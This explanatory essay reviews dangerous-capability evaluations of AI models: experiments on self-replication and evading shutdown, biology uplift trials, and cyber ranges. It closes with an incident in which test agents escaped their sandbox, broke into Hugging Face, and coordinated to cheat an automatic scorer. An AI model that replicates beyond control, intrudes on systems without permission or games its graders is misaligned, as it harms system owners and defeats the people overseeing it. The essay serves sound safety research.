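Sceptics had argued that AI models were too large to move efficiently and that a runaway model would struggle to find enough computing power, according to Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026). Suitable processors are expensive, and most are in data centres, whose owners can monitor them and switch them off. On 12 October 2026 William Zhou and Daniel Freeman, of Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, published experiments that addressed this argument.

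The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) describes two tests. In one, experimenters connected 15 off-brand Android TV boxes, bought for about $55 each ($825 in all), and divided a Google model with 26 billion parameters among them, with two of its layers on each box. The model ran at 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second. In the other, a model with 9 billion parameters tried to get a model running on unfamiliar hardware and succeeded on eight of nine types.

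This experiment makes it hard to argue that a model of this size needs a data centre to run, though it may still need one to be of much use. At 0.39 tokens a second, a 100,000-token job would take about three days. That might be fast enough for a replicator that nobody is looking for, and Anthropic expects such systems to spread slowly, but three days is a long time if someone is actively trying to stop it.

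Cheaper hardware limits the choice of model still further. In *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, Saxton (2026) tried a Google model with 1 billion parameters on a small home computer with 4 gigabytes of memory. He gave it three rules and a list of three devices it could control. It followed the rules but then tried to switch on a garage light that was not on the list and did not exist. This was an informal trial of an older model on one evening, but it illustrates that models that fit on the cheapest devices tend to be the least reliable.

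Zhou and Freeman tested the spreading separately, on eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices behind a firewall. GLM-5.2, a larger openly published model, reached all eight in four of five trials. With so few trials, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from 28% to over 99%. The Dispute Index reports that no other openly published model in the test completed the full cycle. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* adds that models stronger than GLM-5.2 could also complete the cycle. Models with fewer than 30 billion parameters managed many of the steps but could not reliably finish the sequence.

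The researchers had greatly simplified the task. Each imitation device had an open port that required no login, so the model did not have to get past any security. Anthropic therefore calls the result an upper bound on real-world success. The model that directed the copying also ran on a separate server, because the imitation devices were too small for it. Mediafax's *Inteligența artificială ar putea ajunge să se copieze singură* describes the experiment as one model coordinating the spread of another.

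So the two experiments together do not show a replicator that runs on cheap devices. The model on the TV boxes was small enough for them, but models of that size could not reliably complete the cycle. GLM-5.2 could complete it, but needed a bigger computer. *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules* (La Nouvelle Tribune, 2026) quotes Anthropic describing this as a floor and a ceiling that do not yet meet.

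Anthropic has warned that a replicator would be hard to stop because it would have no central point to shut off. The system in the network test did have such a point, since switching off the separate server would have removed the model directing the copying. The warning applies to a future system in which every part, including the part that plans, can move to the captured devices.

Anthropic forecasts that such a system may be close. Zhou and Freeman roughly estimate that a small model will reach GLM-5.2's level by the end of 2026 if small models keep improving at their historical rate. In Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp evaluates models for AI developers and governments, says he would have started to worry around the summer of 2027. A small model at GLM-5.2's level would presumably pass the simplified test, but it would still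 have to get into devices that require a login.

### What the critics dispute

Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security specialist, compared environments like Palisade's to "soft jelly" in an interview with the *Guardian*. He thought the research was valuable but expected the outcome to look much less frightening on a company network with even moderate monitoring (reported in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*).

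Palisade's researchers accept that their targets were weak, but they argue that the barriers will not last because companies are rapidly improving AI agents and hacking is among the fastest-advancing skills. They acknowledge that AI will also help defenders, and leave open which side will gain more. Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director, goes further and says that the point at which nobody could shut down a rogue AI is approaching rapidly.

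O'Reilly's objection is about how high the scores are and Palisade's answer is about their rise over time, so both could be right. A rise from 6% to 81% is good evidence that the agents improved, even if the targets were easy, but the success rate on hardened networks could still have stayed near zero all year. The test will also become less informative, because an agent that already succeeds 81% of the time has little room to improve. Running the same agents against monitored machines would settle more of the disagreement than another year of scores on the old targets.

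Poorly secured targets are more realistic for some devices than for others. A company with security staff does not usually leave a port open without a login, but makers of cheap electronics often secure them badly. Anthropic points to Kimwolf, a botnet (a network of devices hijacked by an attacker) that infected more than two million devices, most of them Android TV boxes. Anthropic's targets therefore probably resembled the devices it is worried about more closely than Palisade's resembled the corporate networks O'Reilly has in mind.

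The same example supports a criticism from Michael Bailey, a Georgia Tech professor who has studied worms since the early 2000s. AI may not add much if criminals can already hijack two million devices with conventional software. Bailey told Engadget that earlier botnets also spread across different kinds of hardware, but that people had to adapt the program to each kind. AI could automate that work. He expects this to change the economics of attack and defence without producing new kinds of attack, and he doesn't think Anthropic demonstrated the automation convincingly.

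The nine-billion-parameter model's success on eight of nine hardware types is some evidence for the automation Bailey means, which is adapting to unfamiliar hardware. But the researchers gave the model access to that hardware, and a botnet has to gain access first. Bailey also calls the term "self-replicating" something of a misnomer here, partly because the researchers had split a model between devices. No single TV box held a complete model, whereas a worm carries everything it needs to each machine it infects.

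Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said that running a small model on cheap TVs was not a security crisis. Geo News quotes him as calling the post an interesting technical paper "with more than a hint of vendor exaggeration". Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, went further, writing that the experiments showed no self-replication, no hacking and no agency, and that the researchers had engineered the set-up to succeed.

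Kurtzer is right about the hacking in the network test, because the devices required no login. He is also right about self-replication if the term means that a system copies all of itself, including the part that controls the rest. His complaint about the set-up is fair too, but Anthropic had disclosed the simplifications and called its result an upper bound. It also stated that a full rogue replicator does not yet exist.

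Martin's remark is a good answer to anyone who treats the TV boxes as an emergency, but it does not address the narrower conclusion that hardware is a weaker barrier than people had assumed. Other specialists gave that conclusion more weight. Zhengxiong Li of the University of Colorado Denver worried about a worm that could improvise ways to hijack devices, and thought it might be hard to contain once it had spread to many of them. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology thought the scenario was reasonable to consider after the incidents of the preceding months, but cautioned that nobody yet knows how likely it is.

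Most of these people agree about what happened in the experiments but disagree about how soon the missing parts will follow. Anthropic's estimate for small models is at least specific enough to check, since by early 2027 anyone will be able to run the best small models on the same kind of test.

### What component and end-to-end tests leave out

Component tests do not measure whether a model can carry out the steps in sequence. In a typical component task, the evaluators prepare the starting point as if the earlier steps had gone well, with the files in place. A model that carries out the whole sequence has to start each step from whatever state it left in the last one. It may have lost a password, filled a disk or misunderstood which machine it was on. High scores on separate tasks therefore do not guarantee success at the whole sequence, even before accounting for how the chances of failure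 at each step compound.

Component scores can also understate the danger, because evaluators choose the components with a particular route in mind. RepliBench's components include earning money and buying computing power. In Palisade's 2026 tests, the agents needed to do neither, because they took over other people's computers. A developer who had ruled out replication because a model could not pass identity checks or buy cloud computing would have missed this route.

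End-to-end tests include joining the steps together but leave out other parts of self-replication. The table compares these tests by what the system copied and where the model in charge was running, because a copy can continue the process by itself only if it includes everything the process requires.

| Test | What the system copied | Where the model in charge ran | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
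| Fudan, two models | Itself | On the researchers' machine | 50% and 90% |
| Palisade Research, Qwen | Itself | On each captured machine in turn | 6% to 33% |
| Palisade Research, Opus 4.6 | Qwen | On Anthropic's servers | 81% |
| Guan and colleagues | Itself, using openly published models | Partly on captured machines | About 37% |
| Anthropic, GLM-5.2 | Another model | On a separate server | 4 of 5 trials |

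The success rates are not comparable, because the models had different targets and received different help. But the two highest rates against other machines, Opus's and GLM-5.2's, come from tests in which the model in charge did not copy itself. Someone could stop such a system by shutting down the server or closing an account. Systems succeeded less often in tests where the whole system moved to machines it had broken into, but the experiments differ in too many ways to show that moving the whole system was the reason.

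A system may also be able to replicate without moving any weights, which tests that count only copied weights would miss. *Personality self-replicators*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, discusses agents whose instructions and memory fit in a few text files. Such an agent could copy the files to another computer and continue there with a model that somebody else runs. The post notes that weights are hard to steal because the files are very large and some developers have begun to guard against theft. Small text files avoid this problem, so this route is easier to begin. It may also be easier to stop, because the copy would still depend on access to a model, which a commercial provider could cut off.

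None of the end-to-end tests measures how well a replicator would withstand people trying to remove it. This matters because a population of copies grows only if each copy makes, on average, more than one other before it disappears. If every attempt has the same chance *p* of success, a copy has to make more than 1/*p* attempts in its lifetime. At 6% that is about 17 attempts, at 33% about three, and at 81% just over one. Palisade's rising scores therefore matter, because an agent that succeeds more often can spread even if each copy survives only briefly.

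But *p* is the only part of this calculation that the tests measure, and they measure it on weak targets. The number of attempts depends on how many suitable machines a copy can find and how soon somebody notices it. During an outbreak, *p* would probably fall as defenders repaired the weaknesses.

Past botnets offer some evidence about how long infections last. Mirai was a botnet that disrupted much of the internet in 2016. When internet providers quarantined customers with infected devices, 92% of the infections were gone within 14 days, according to La Nouvelle Tribune. When customers weren't notified, 74% were gone in the same period. If the same share of the remaining infections disappeared each day, a quarantined customer's device would stay infected for about five and a half days on average.

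A model spread over 15 TV boxes would be more fragile than that, because each box holds a different part of it. If the boxes dropped out independently at the same rate, the first would be gone after about nine hours on average. By then the model would have produced only about 12,000 tokens, and it would stop unless it replaced the missing part. Mirai's figures may not carry over to other devices, and a system with spare copies would last longer. But keeping a model running under these conditions is a demanding task. The closest published test is RepliBench's work on keeping access to a computer, which was one of the areas where the models of 2025 struggled.

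## Do biology tests measure help towards a weapon?

Researchers have come closest to testing the harm itself in biology. In the summer of 2025 a group in Massachusetts gave 153 novices a working laboratory and had them practise related skills on harmless materials. Other researchers have given models exam questions, or had people write laboratory plans with and without a model. Comparing the results gives some idea of how well the written tests predict performance in the laboratory. Models that beat experts on written tests made little measurable difference in the laboratory, though the trial had too few successes to rule out an effect.

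An attacker would need knowledge, practical laboratory skill, the right materials, somewhere to work unnoticed and probably months to do the work. Few of these tests measure anything beyond knowledge, and none can measure intent.

### Knowledge questions

The biology tests that are easiest to run are sets of exam questions. One of the most common, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), is explicitly a proxy and has 1,273 multiple-choice questions on biology and 408 on chemistry. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, a review for the research group Epoch AI, think that many of its questions resemble a science quiz. They suggest this is because its makers wanted to help developers train hazardous knowledge out of models, not to measure practical skill. In another common test, ProtocolQA, the model has to find errors that the makers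 put into published laboratory instructions, but a real attacker could look up the correct version.

Ho and Berg have more confidence in the Virology Capabilities Test. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, built it around problems that arise in virology laboratories, and designed the questions so that nobody could answer them by searching the internet. Many of the questions include images. Expert virologists who were allowed to search the internet averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. Anthropic reports a score of 56% for Claude Mythos 5, which it released in June 2026.

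The experts' low score shows that this test is only weakly related to laboratory work. Virologists who answer about a fifth of the questions correctly can still grow viruses, while a model that answers more than half cannot do the physical work. The test measures how good a model's advice is once somebody has noticed a problem and described it in technical terms, but a novice might not notice the problem or describe it that way.

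Ho and Berg conclude that a low score on such tests is good evidence that a model adds little risk, but a high score is ambiguous. Low scores are now rare, and by June 2025 models were near the maximum on most of the biology tests with published descriptions, with the virology test the main exception. The UK AI Security Institute has found models that score up to 60% above PhD-level experts on its own biology questions, but says knowledge alone is "far from sufficient" to match the laboratory support that a PhD researcher gives.

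When Ho and Berg reviewed eight AI companies, developers still relied heavily on question sets, which made up about 40% of Anthropic's biology evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. As far as Ho and Berg knew, xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek had not said whether they tested for biological risk.

### Plans on paper

A written plan is closer to something an attacker would use. The UK AI Security Institute has models write protocols, the step-by-step instructions that laboratory workers follow, and scores them from 1 to 10. A score below 5 means the protocol lacks something essential. Another language model does the grading, so the institute checked the scores by having people carry out selected protocols in a laboratory. Models began to produce feasible protocols in late 2024.

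The institute then had non-experts write protocols for recreating a virus, some with frontier models and some with only the internet. The odds of writing a feasible one were 4.7 times as high with a model (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reported this as "almost five times more likely", which is a different claim. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so they grow faster than the chance itself. If 5% of the internet group had succeeded, odds 4.7 times as high would mean that about 20% of the model group did, or four times the rate. If half of the internet group had succeeded, it would mean 82%, less than twice the rate. The institute reported the ratio without the two success rates, so readers can't tell which example is closer to the truth.

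Transformer also wrote that the institute had tested this ability in a real laboratory. That work checked selected protocols, and the institute does not report that the non-experts carried out what they had written.

Anthropic ran a trial of Claude Opus 4, also on paper, with a more alarming task. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had basic internet resources, and others also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. Such a plan covers more of the route to a weapon than a protocol does, but Ho and Berg could not tell what the scores meant. The internet group scored 25%, and Anthropic had set its threshold for significant additional risk at five times that group's score. That would be 125%, which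 is impossible unless the scale goes above 100%, and Anthropic had published neither the scale's range nor the marking scheme.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports a larger comparison, with a result in the same direction as the UK institute's. Novices worked on eight sets of computer-based problems relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting the full benefit of the models' abilities. Nearly 90% of participants also said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards.

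These trials improve on exam questions because they include a person and a comparison group, but they don't test anything that happens after the plan is written. A plan can omit a small hand movement that determines whether cells survive, and the grader may not notice.

### A trial in a real laboratory

Critics had been asking for tests closer to laboratory practice. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) called for precise threat models and realistic experiments with clear controls. In a small pilot study, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), volunteers with no laboratory experience attempted a common but complex procedure. Some used an AI system and the internet, while others used only the internet.

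Soon after, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran the largest public trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). The researchers, mainly at Active Site, a research group in Cambridge, Massachusetts, recruited 153 people. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the main techniques. Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI, and 77 to use the internet plus the then-current models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests) switched off. Both groups had received four hours of training in using such models.

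The five tasks were accurate pipetting, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring genetic material. Together they imitate the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant items. They could try as often as they liked. The assessors did not know which group had produced each sample.

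The researchers decided in advance that the main result would be how many people completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with models completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

The models did seem to help with parts of the work. In cell culture, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and the model group finished about six days sooner. The difference in success rates was not quite statistically significant across all participants (P = 0.059), but it was significant among those who attended at least 35 sessions. Hong and colleagues also divided the four tasks after pipetting into 22 steps, and a larger share of the model group reached every step except the final step of assembling DNA.

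### What nine successes can show

The trial had only nine successes in all, too few to show that the models were harmless. The model group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, but two more successes would have given the model group the higher rate. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with the models cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or raising it to more than two and a half times the internet group's.

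The trial could not rule out the effect that people had expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% with the internet and 40.4% with a model. Subject experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% with the internet and 27% with a model. In both cases the success rate roughly doubles with a model, and a doubling lies inside the interval. The researchers calculated that a trial with so few successes had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

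The trial doesn't establish danger either. The clearest gain was in cell culture, but the researchers compared several outcomes without adjusting for the number of comparisons. They also combined all five tasks in an analysis they hadn't planned beforehand. It suggests that people with a model were 1.42 times as likely to succeed on a typical task, with a 95% credible interval (the range that probably contains the true value, given the analysis's assumptions) from 0.74 to 2.62. The estimated probability that models help at all is 85.5%. For the three central tasks, the same analysis gives a ratio of 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

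Hong and colleagues conclude that the average benefit per task was probably modest. This is a fair conclusion for beginners who used mid-2025 models for eight weeks, but a modest benefit may still matter. If a model multiplied the internet group's 6.6% success rate by 2.62, about 17% of people would complete the sequence. Whether that is tolerable depends on how many people would try and how much harm one success could do.

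About 94% of participants did not complete the central tasks, although the researchers supplied the laboratory, equipment and materials. This is good evidence that the practical work was still a serious obstacle, with or without a model. But five beginners overcame it in eight weeks using only the internet, and more than half of the internet group learned to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be much harder. Some barriers may have been lower than people thought even before models were available.

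None of the nine had done everything a weapon would require. They didn't have to acquire materials or set up a laboratory, they completed the steps as separate exercises rather than as one continuous process, and the researchers had simplified some of the work, especially the DNA assembly. These differences made the trial easier than making a weapon. But a determined attacker could take longer than eight weeks, practise at home and get help from other people, all of which the trial prohibited. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case.

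### Why paper and laboratory results differ

The table lists the main comparisons. Each ratio is the result with a model divided by the result with the internet alone.

| Study | What people did | What the ratio compares | Ratio and 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Wrote a protocol for recreating a virus | Odds of a feasible protocol | 4.7 (2.8 to 7.9) |
| Zhang | Solved problems on a computer | Accuracy | 4.16 (2.63 to 6.87) |
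| Hong and colleagues | Completed three laboratory tasks | Chance of success | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Hong and colleagues, pooled afterwards | Attempted a typical laboratory task | Chance of success | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |

The fourfold advantage on paper can't be compared directly with the laboratory results, because the ratios use different measures. In the cell-culture task, people with models were 1.25 times as likely to succeed, but the same result can be expressed as about 1.8 times the odds of success. The studies also used different participants, models and tasks. Nobody has published a trial in which the same novices wrote a protocol and then tried to follow it, which would show directly how much of the advantage carries over to the laboratory.

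Records from Hong and colleagues' trial suggest that the models' mistakes partly explain why they didn't help people more. In the DNA task, models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. People with models placed their first orders sooner, but were about as likely as people without them to order the right things. A virologist might have caught these mistakes, but a beginner has little to check an answer against and may not know what to ask next.

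Some skills are also hard to teach in text. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Participants in the model group could upload photographs of their work for advice, but 40% never did. The model group's belief that models were helping declined between the second week and the eighth, while the internet group became more convinced that a model would have helped.

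The UK institute's own laboratory studies sound more worrying. It reports that novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with a model, and that those who used it more were more likely to succeed. But it gives no numbers and doesn't say how often novices succeeded without a model. Keener participants may also have both used the model more and worked harder, which could explain the link between use and success. Hong and colleagues found no clear link between amount of use and success in cell culture, though their estimate was too imprecise to rule one out. The two sets of laboratory results may not conflict, since novices could succeed with a model even if it made little difference.

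### From test results to verdicts

Developers have to decide what to do with a new model before anyone can run an eight-week trial on it. Anthropic publishes a system card, an account of tests and risks, with each major model, so outsiders can follow much of its reasoning. Anthropic's CB-1 threshold covers significant help with known weapons for people with basic technical training. CB-2 covers new weapons, and a model reaches it if it can replace the experts whose scarcity is now the main obstacle to developing them.

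Anthropic decided in June 2026 to treat Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It came to the same verdict on Claude Opus 5 and, "with some uncertainty", on Mythos 5.1 in September.

Anthropic says it's hard to be fully confident whether Mythos 5 passes CB-1, but that the model's information could save even experts substantial time. Earlier models did well enough that Anthropic could not rule out CB-1 for them, so it would now need compelling evidence to classify a stronger model as safe. The automated tests contribute little to this judgement. Mythos 5 scored 0.77 and 0.91 on two long virology tasks, where Anthropic considers a score above 0.80 notable. In a test of getting past the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders, it succeeded for two of ten pathogens, which fell short of even the lower level of concern, but Anthropic still kept the safeguards.

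Whether Mythos 5 had reached CB-2 was harder to judge. The strongest evidence that it had came from a defensive exercise, in which six biologists with doctorates each worked with an expert in using language models. Each pair had Mythos 5 and 16 hours to design protection for a crop against an imaginary engineered disease. Three pairs included a specialist in plant disease. Two of the three pairs without a specialist produced better plans than any of the pairs with one, and graders estimated that such plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

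Anthropic infers that the model may have cancelled out the specialists' advantage. But no pair worked without the model, so nobody knows whether the specialists would otherwise have won. Chance is also a plausible explanation. With only six pairs, a random ranking would put non-specialists in the top two places one time in five.

The evidence against CB-2 was that Mythos 5 rarely produced new ideas and often failed to recognise a bad plan. Reviewers repeatedly had to make it withdraw optimistic designs, and it sometimes continued with a plan after identifying its flaw. In another exercise, five teams that each included a biologist used the model to construct catastrophic scenarios, and every plan had critical gaps. Anthropic could not test any of the model's biological designs in a laboratory.

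Anthropic also gave less weight to high scores because, in its experience, models do worse in real work than on well-specified tests. This adjustment is sensible, and the laboratory trial supports it. But Anthropic treats uncertainty differently at the two thresholds. It assumed that a model had reached CB-1 when it could not tell, but judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2 even though the model came near the border.

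The wording of the threshold also mattered. In its earlier card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic described CB-2 as the ability to "significantly help" groups such as moderately resourced teams with expert support, and to do so with weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. It acknowledged that, on a very literal reading, many models already gave such teams significant help by making them more productive. Anthropic said that it meant something closer to continuous access to a world-leading expert, and that it would probably revise the text. Under version 3.3 of its policy, a model meets the threshold only if it can substitute for such experts. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that Anthropic calls this a clarification, not a substantive change.

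Under the new wording, a model can speed up a weapons team considerably without meeting the threshold. Anthropic thinks Mythos 5 can probably do this and could materially improve an expert team's chances of success. The revision also lowered the required severity, so the weapon no longer has to be far worse than COVID-19. The CB-2 verdicts on Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 are therefore based on somewhat different criteria.

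Anthropic also added filters that block advanced biology research in the public version, Claude Fable 5, and offered the full abilities only to vetted users. A wrong verdict on CB-2 would therefore do less damage than if a model judged below the threshold were released without these protections.

### Do the tests support the verdicts?

Critics have called these verdicts both too reassuring and too alarming. In 2024 OpenAI reported that its o1-preview model was significantly more useful than Google for helping trained experts plan an attack, but could not meaningfully help novices. Luca Righetti objected in *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear* (CBRN means chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). He thought the results left open whether the model could help novices, because it had scored at or near expert level on two of three multiple-choice tests. It did worse on the third, but might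 have improved with better tools or repeated attempts.

Righetti objected that OpenAI had offered too little evidence of safety. In *Dangerous capability tests should be harder*, he argued for more demanding tests because a good score on an easy one shows little. He later became a senior author of Hong and colleagues' trial, whose results support his view that knowledge tests are a poor guide. In this case, though, the scores had made the models look more helpful to novices than the trial could confirm.

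When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it activated stronger protections as a "precautionary and provisional" measure, because it could not clearly rule out that the model would help novices obtain weapons. Ho and Berg reviewed this decision and found that the available tests did not provide strong evidence of such help. The tests had not measured hands-on skill or access to a laboratory, which are the main reasons sceptics give for doubting the danger. Ho and Berg still thought the decision was largely justified, because the tests made the danger plausible and nobody had better evidence to rule it out.

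That defence holds only because adding safeguards requires less proof than claiming that a model is dangerous. Opus 4 was among the models in Hong and colleagues' trial, so the trial is the closest thing to a direct check on Anthropic's decision. It found no significant benefit on the main outcome, which weakens any claim that these models had already enabled novices to acquire the necessary skills. But it could not rule out a doubling of success, so the original concern remained.

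When developers restrict a model's help with biology as a precaution, the people who lose access are mostly legitimate scientists. Anthropic admits that it favoured broad coverage over precision in Fable 5's filters so that it could release the model sooner. If the biology tests greatly overstate how useful a model is to attackers, these scientists are losing access for little benefit. The argument for accepting that loss is that developers can relax a filter later but could not undo an epidemic.

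*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside review, agreed with Anthropic that the model had probably not reached CB-2, but questioned how the company reached that conclusion. Anthropic relied mainly on the subjective judgements of a small number of experts, possibly fewer than ten, only three of whom assessed chemical weapons. It also disclosed no outside check of its chemical and biological findings, though it had given third parties access for other risks. The reviewers also suspected that one automated test understated the model's ability, because they estimated that the people it competed against had two to ten times the resources.

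More laboratory trials would help, but they are slow. Hong and colleagues finished theirs in August 2025 and published it in February 2026. That same month, Anthropic assessed Opus 4.6, which is newer than any model in the trial. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* recommends repeating such studies regularly, and Ho and Berg suggest doing so about every six months. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* accepts that uplift studies provide the strongest evidence but defends automated tests as an important level below them. SecureBio makes such tests, so it has an interest in defending them. Still, a developer planning a release next month has time to run a question set but not an eight-week trial.

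## Do cyber tests predict what models do on real systems?

Hacking is the only dangerous capability for which evaluators can compare test scores with real events. In 2026 models found many flaws in widely used software, and models under test broke into the systems of at least four organisations without permission. These events prove that models can hack outside simulations, but they are a poor check on the scores because most were accidents that happened while evaluators were trying to measure something else.

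### Puzzles, known flaws and simulated networks

The simplest cyber test is a puzzle called "capture the flag". Evaluators hide secret text, the flag, in a small system with a deliberate weakness, and the model has to exploit the weakness to retrieve the flag. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) uses such puzzles at four levels of difficulty. No model could complete an expert-level puzzle before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at these 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. But each puzzle tests a particular skill in isolation, and a real attack can require dozens of steps across many machines.

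Other tests use known flaws in real software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes ExploitGym, which contains 898 flaws from a browser component, the Linux operating system and other programs. The model gets a description of a flaw and has to turn it into a working attack. It doesn't have to find the flaw itself, and the test switches off standard protections that an attacker would normally face. A similar test, ExploitBench, leaves them on. ExploitGym's designers also estimated that only 60–70% of its flaws allow the required attack, so the highest possible score is about 65%.

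Simulated networks, or cyber ranges, are the cyber tests closest to a whole attack. The model has to plan and use what it finds on one machine to get into the next. But the designers arrange the weaknesses in a sequence, so a route to the goal always exists. A real network may have no such route, and much of what an attacker finds there leads nowhere. OpenAI runs its own 15 ranges and counts one as solved if the model succeeds in any of 16 attempts. That rule is realistic only for an attacker who can retry unnoticed.

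### A 32-step attack on a simulated company

AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a corporate network that ends with the theft of sensitive data from an internal database. It has 32 steps grouped into nine milestones (*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, 2026). AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it.

In April 2026 AISI reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Most of that lead came from the three complete runs. They account for 96 of Mythos Preview's roughly 220 steps, so its other seven attempts averaged about 18, only slightly more than Opus 4.6's average.

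AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The rise from the earlier Mythos version's 3 to 6 is weak evidence of improvement by itself, because two equally good versions would differ by at least this much more than a third of the time. But the newer version was also the first model to finish a second range, Cooling Tower, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

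Cooling Tower focuses on the technology that controls industrial equipment. The April version of the model had failed it, but had got stuck in the part of the range that consists of ordinary office technology, so its ability to attack industrial equipment was left largely untested. For this reason, AISI warned against concluding that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems.

AISI also qualifies the successes. The model starts with access to the network, so the test doesn't cover breaking in. The networks are small, with no active defenders or defensive tools, and the model isn't penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once it had access, but could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

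The test has no penalty for being noticed, and adding one could change the result a great deal. Suppose defenders have a 5% chance of noticing each of the 32 steps and stop the attack when they do. An attacker would get through all 32 unnoticed only 19% of the time (0.95³²), so a model that finishes 60% of its attempts on the undefended range would finish about 12%. With a 1% chance of detection per step, it would finish about 43%. Nobody knows which detection rate is closer for a given company, and a model might also work more quietly if being noticed could end its attack. AISI plans ranges with monitoring and defenders who respond during the attack, partly because the best models are becoming too good to distinguish by their results on undefended ranges.

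### Flaws in software that people use

In April, Anthropic gave selected companies access to Mythos Preview to look for weaknesses in their own software, and offered up to $100 million in credits to pay for it. Epoch AI counted the serious flaws that 21 notable organisations recorded publicly. The count was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May.

The increase is hard to attribute to the model's ability alone, because the companies also spent much more on the search. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. AISLE, a security start-up, claims that some small, openly published models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic used to showcase Mythos Preview. However, recognising a flaw can be easier than finding it in a large program.

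Software developers' accounts vary. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, considered Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers. In curl, a widely used program for transferring data, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model was better at finding flaws than earlier tools. But curl is among the most heavily audited programs, and its maintainers had already checked it with several AI tools, so there may have been little left to find.

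The field evidence and the test scores also measure different skills. Epoch AI combined about 15 cyber benchmarks and found a large jump with Mythos Preview, but these benchmarks mostly measure how well a model exploits flaws. The best models had already nearly mastered every benchmark Epoch AI knew of for finding flaws in source code. A rise in the number of flaws found therefore can't confirm a rise in exploitation scores. Anthropic's own work with real software is closer to what the benchmarks measure. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview could often turn a flaw into an attack that runs the attacker's code, which earlier models rarely managed.

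Companies were also looking for flaws in their own programs, with nobody trying to stop them. Until July, there was little public evidence of what the newest models could do to a system without its owner's permission.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

That month OpenAI was using ExploitGym to measure the cyber ability of several models, with some safeguards switched off. The agents were supposed to have no contact with the internet or each other, but between 11 and 13 July some of them broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the attack mainly to an unreleased research model about the same size as GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

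In its technical report, OpenAI says that agents ran code on 41 of the worker processes behind Hugging Face's live dataset service, gained administrator-level access to parts of its infrastructure, and downloaded four private code repositories. The agents went from controlling one worker to having high-level access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours. They did several things that AISI's range also tests, such as moving between machines and obtaining credentials, but on a system that a company was using and defending.

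METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how ExploitGym's automatic scorer worked so they could cheat it. Many had received impossible tasks. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. METR's account is limited because its investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents, which they call often unreliable, to read over a thousand long transcripts.

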